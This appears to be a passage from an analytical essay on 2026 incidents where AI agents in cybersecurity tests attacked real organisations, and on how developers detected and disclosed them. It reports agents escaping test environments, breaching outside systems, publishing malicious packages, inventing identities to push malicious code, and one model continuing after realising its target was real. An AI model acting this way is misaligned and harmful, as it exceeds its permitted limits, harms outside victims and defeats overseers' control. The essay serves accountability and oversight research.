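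On July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack, Anthropic began to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. The next day, it found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations in three separate exercises, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

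In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outsiders' computers, including one at a security company.

Anthropic did not know about the earliest incident for between 85 and 114 days. It told Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27 and the public on July 30, six days after finding out. The two affected organisations it had reached by then had not noticed anything. Hugging Face, itself a victim, had published a notice that led OpenAI to come forward, and OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look for incidents of its own. Hugging Face's decision to publish therefore helped expose three breaches elsewhere.

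Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six were involved in the breaches. An outside auditor who read 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A sample chosen by the developer, or even a random one, would be nearly useless for events this rare, so auditors need to be able to search all of a developer's records.

AISI's agents misbehaved far more often, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). A random sample of 30 runs would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one of those ten. In the worst sequence, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

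Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because some agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online, so the runs were not independent.

AISI's security staff discovered the incident on July 28 when they saw unusual data leaving its network; monitoring of the test itself did not reveal it. AISI stopped the runs within an hour. It published its account a week later, only ten days after the first unsanctioned action, having worked with GitHub, the website that hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left there. AISI found no resulting harm but admitted that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

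The Medicare case involved delays in both detection and disclosure. OpenAI's agent entered the portal on June 18, and the incident became public 97 days later. The company's security team had recorded it by August 12. If OpenAI first learned of it around then, detection took about 55 days and disclosure about 42 more. If it knew sooner, disclosure took up more of the 97 days.

Better monitoring could reduce the first part, and developers have their own reasons to want that, since an agent that attacks outsiders may attack them too, as OpenAI's did. They have much weaker reasons to reduce the second part. OpenAI's Kai Chen told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosure. Koch quotes Sam Altman as saying of his company's delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

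### Disclosures that nobody forced

Developers sometimes disclose these incidents before anyone catches them. Anthropic went public when it could have told only the three organisations, two of which had noticed nothing, and no reporter seems to have been asking. AISI disclosed embarrassing news about its own laboratory within a week.

OpenAI also disclosed cases voluntarily. On July 20, the day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it described how an unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Its six reports of September 16 added cases that nobody outside the company had known about. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

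Some of this openness predates the July attack on Hugging Face. METR's Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March, had documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehavior across the major companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Few people outside the field took much notice of them. In response to the attack, METR asked developers to keep systematic logs of incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the developers' investigations.

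These disclosures show that some developers will report incidents without being caught first, but not how often, because nobody can count the incidents that developers found and kept to themselves. A company's record of disclosure is also a poor guide to what it hasn't disclosed. OpenAI volunteered several cases but stayed silent about the wiki until Reuters reported it.

A developer that discloses an incident first also gets to describe it first. Anthropic called its breaches closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because it had wrongly told the models that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. That description fits most of what happened. But in all four runs of the most serious exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company it was attacking was real, and that did not make it stop. Anthropic reported this itself, and noted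 that its newest model had stopped when it realised the same thing. It cautioned against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. It was discussing an independent review with METR, and promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript within a week.

### What the victims could see

When an AI agent attacks somebody from inside a developer's test, the victim is the only outsider with first-hand evidence, and that evidence is usually poor. Even Hugging Face, a technology company that uses AI to monitor its own network, could not tell whose agents had attacked it. The organisations that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusion. In AISI's case, a maintainer was suspicious of the malicious code and refused it, and a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment. Neither needed to know that a British government laboratory was running the agent to take these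 precautions.

Wilbur Tennant was in a similar position when his cattle were dying, because the explanation was in DuPont's files. Agents that companies use internally are more like DuPont's chemical than Volkswagen's cars, which outsiders could test on public roads.

AI incidents can be much easier to investigate than corporate harms, which is encouraging. Robert Bilott had to sort DuPont's files by hand before he could say what the company had known, whereas Anthropic identified all three of its incidents the day after it began reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. An AI developer that keeps full transcripts has a far more complete record of its agents' conduct than most companies have of their own, and can search it far more easily. The difficulty is who can order the search. Anthropic chose to review its own runs, but an evaluator can look only where its agreement allows. When members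 of Congress asked OpenAI about other incidents, the company was "refusing to tell" them, in a phrase Koch quotes.

The records are also useful only if investigators can read them reliably. Alan Chan, a research fellow at the think tank GovAI, told reporters in September that the AI tools investigators had used on the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. He said that models inside the companies may not have had much safety testing before staff start using them, and that the public can't entirely trust developers to report on the models' safety. By then, AISI was rechecking its own earlier tests for similar behaviour it might have missed.
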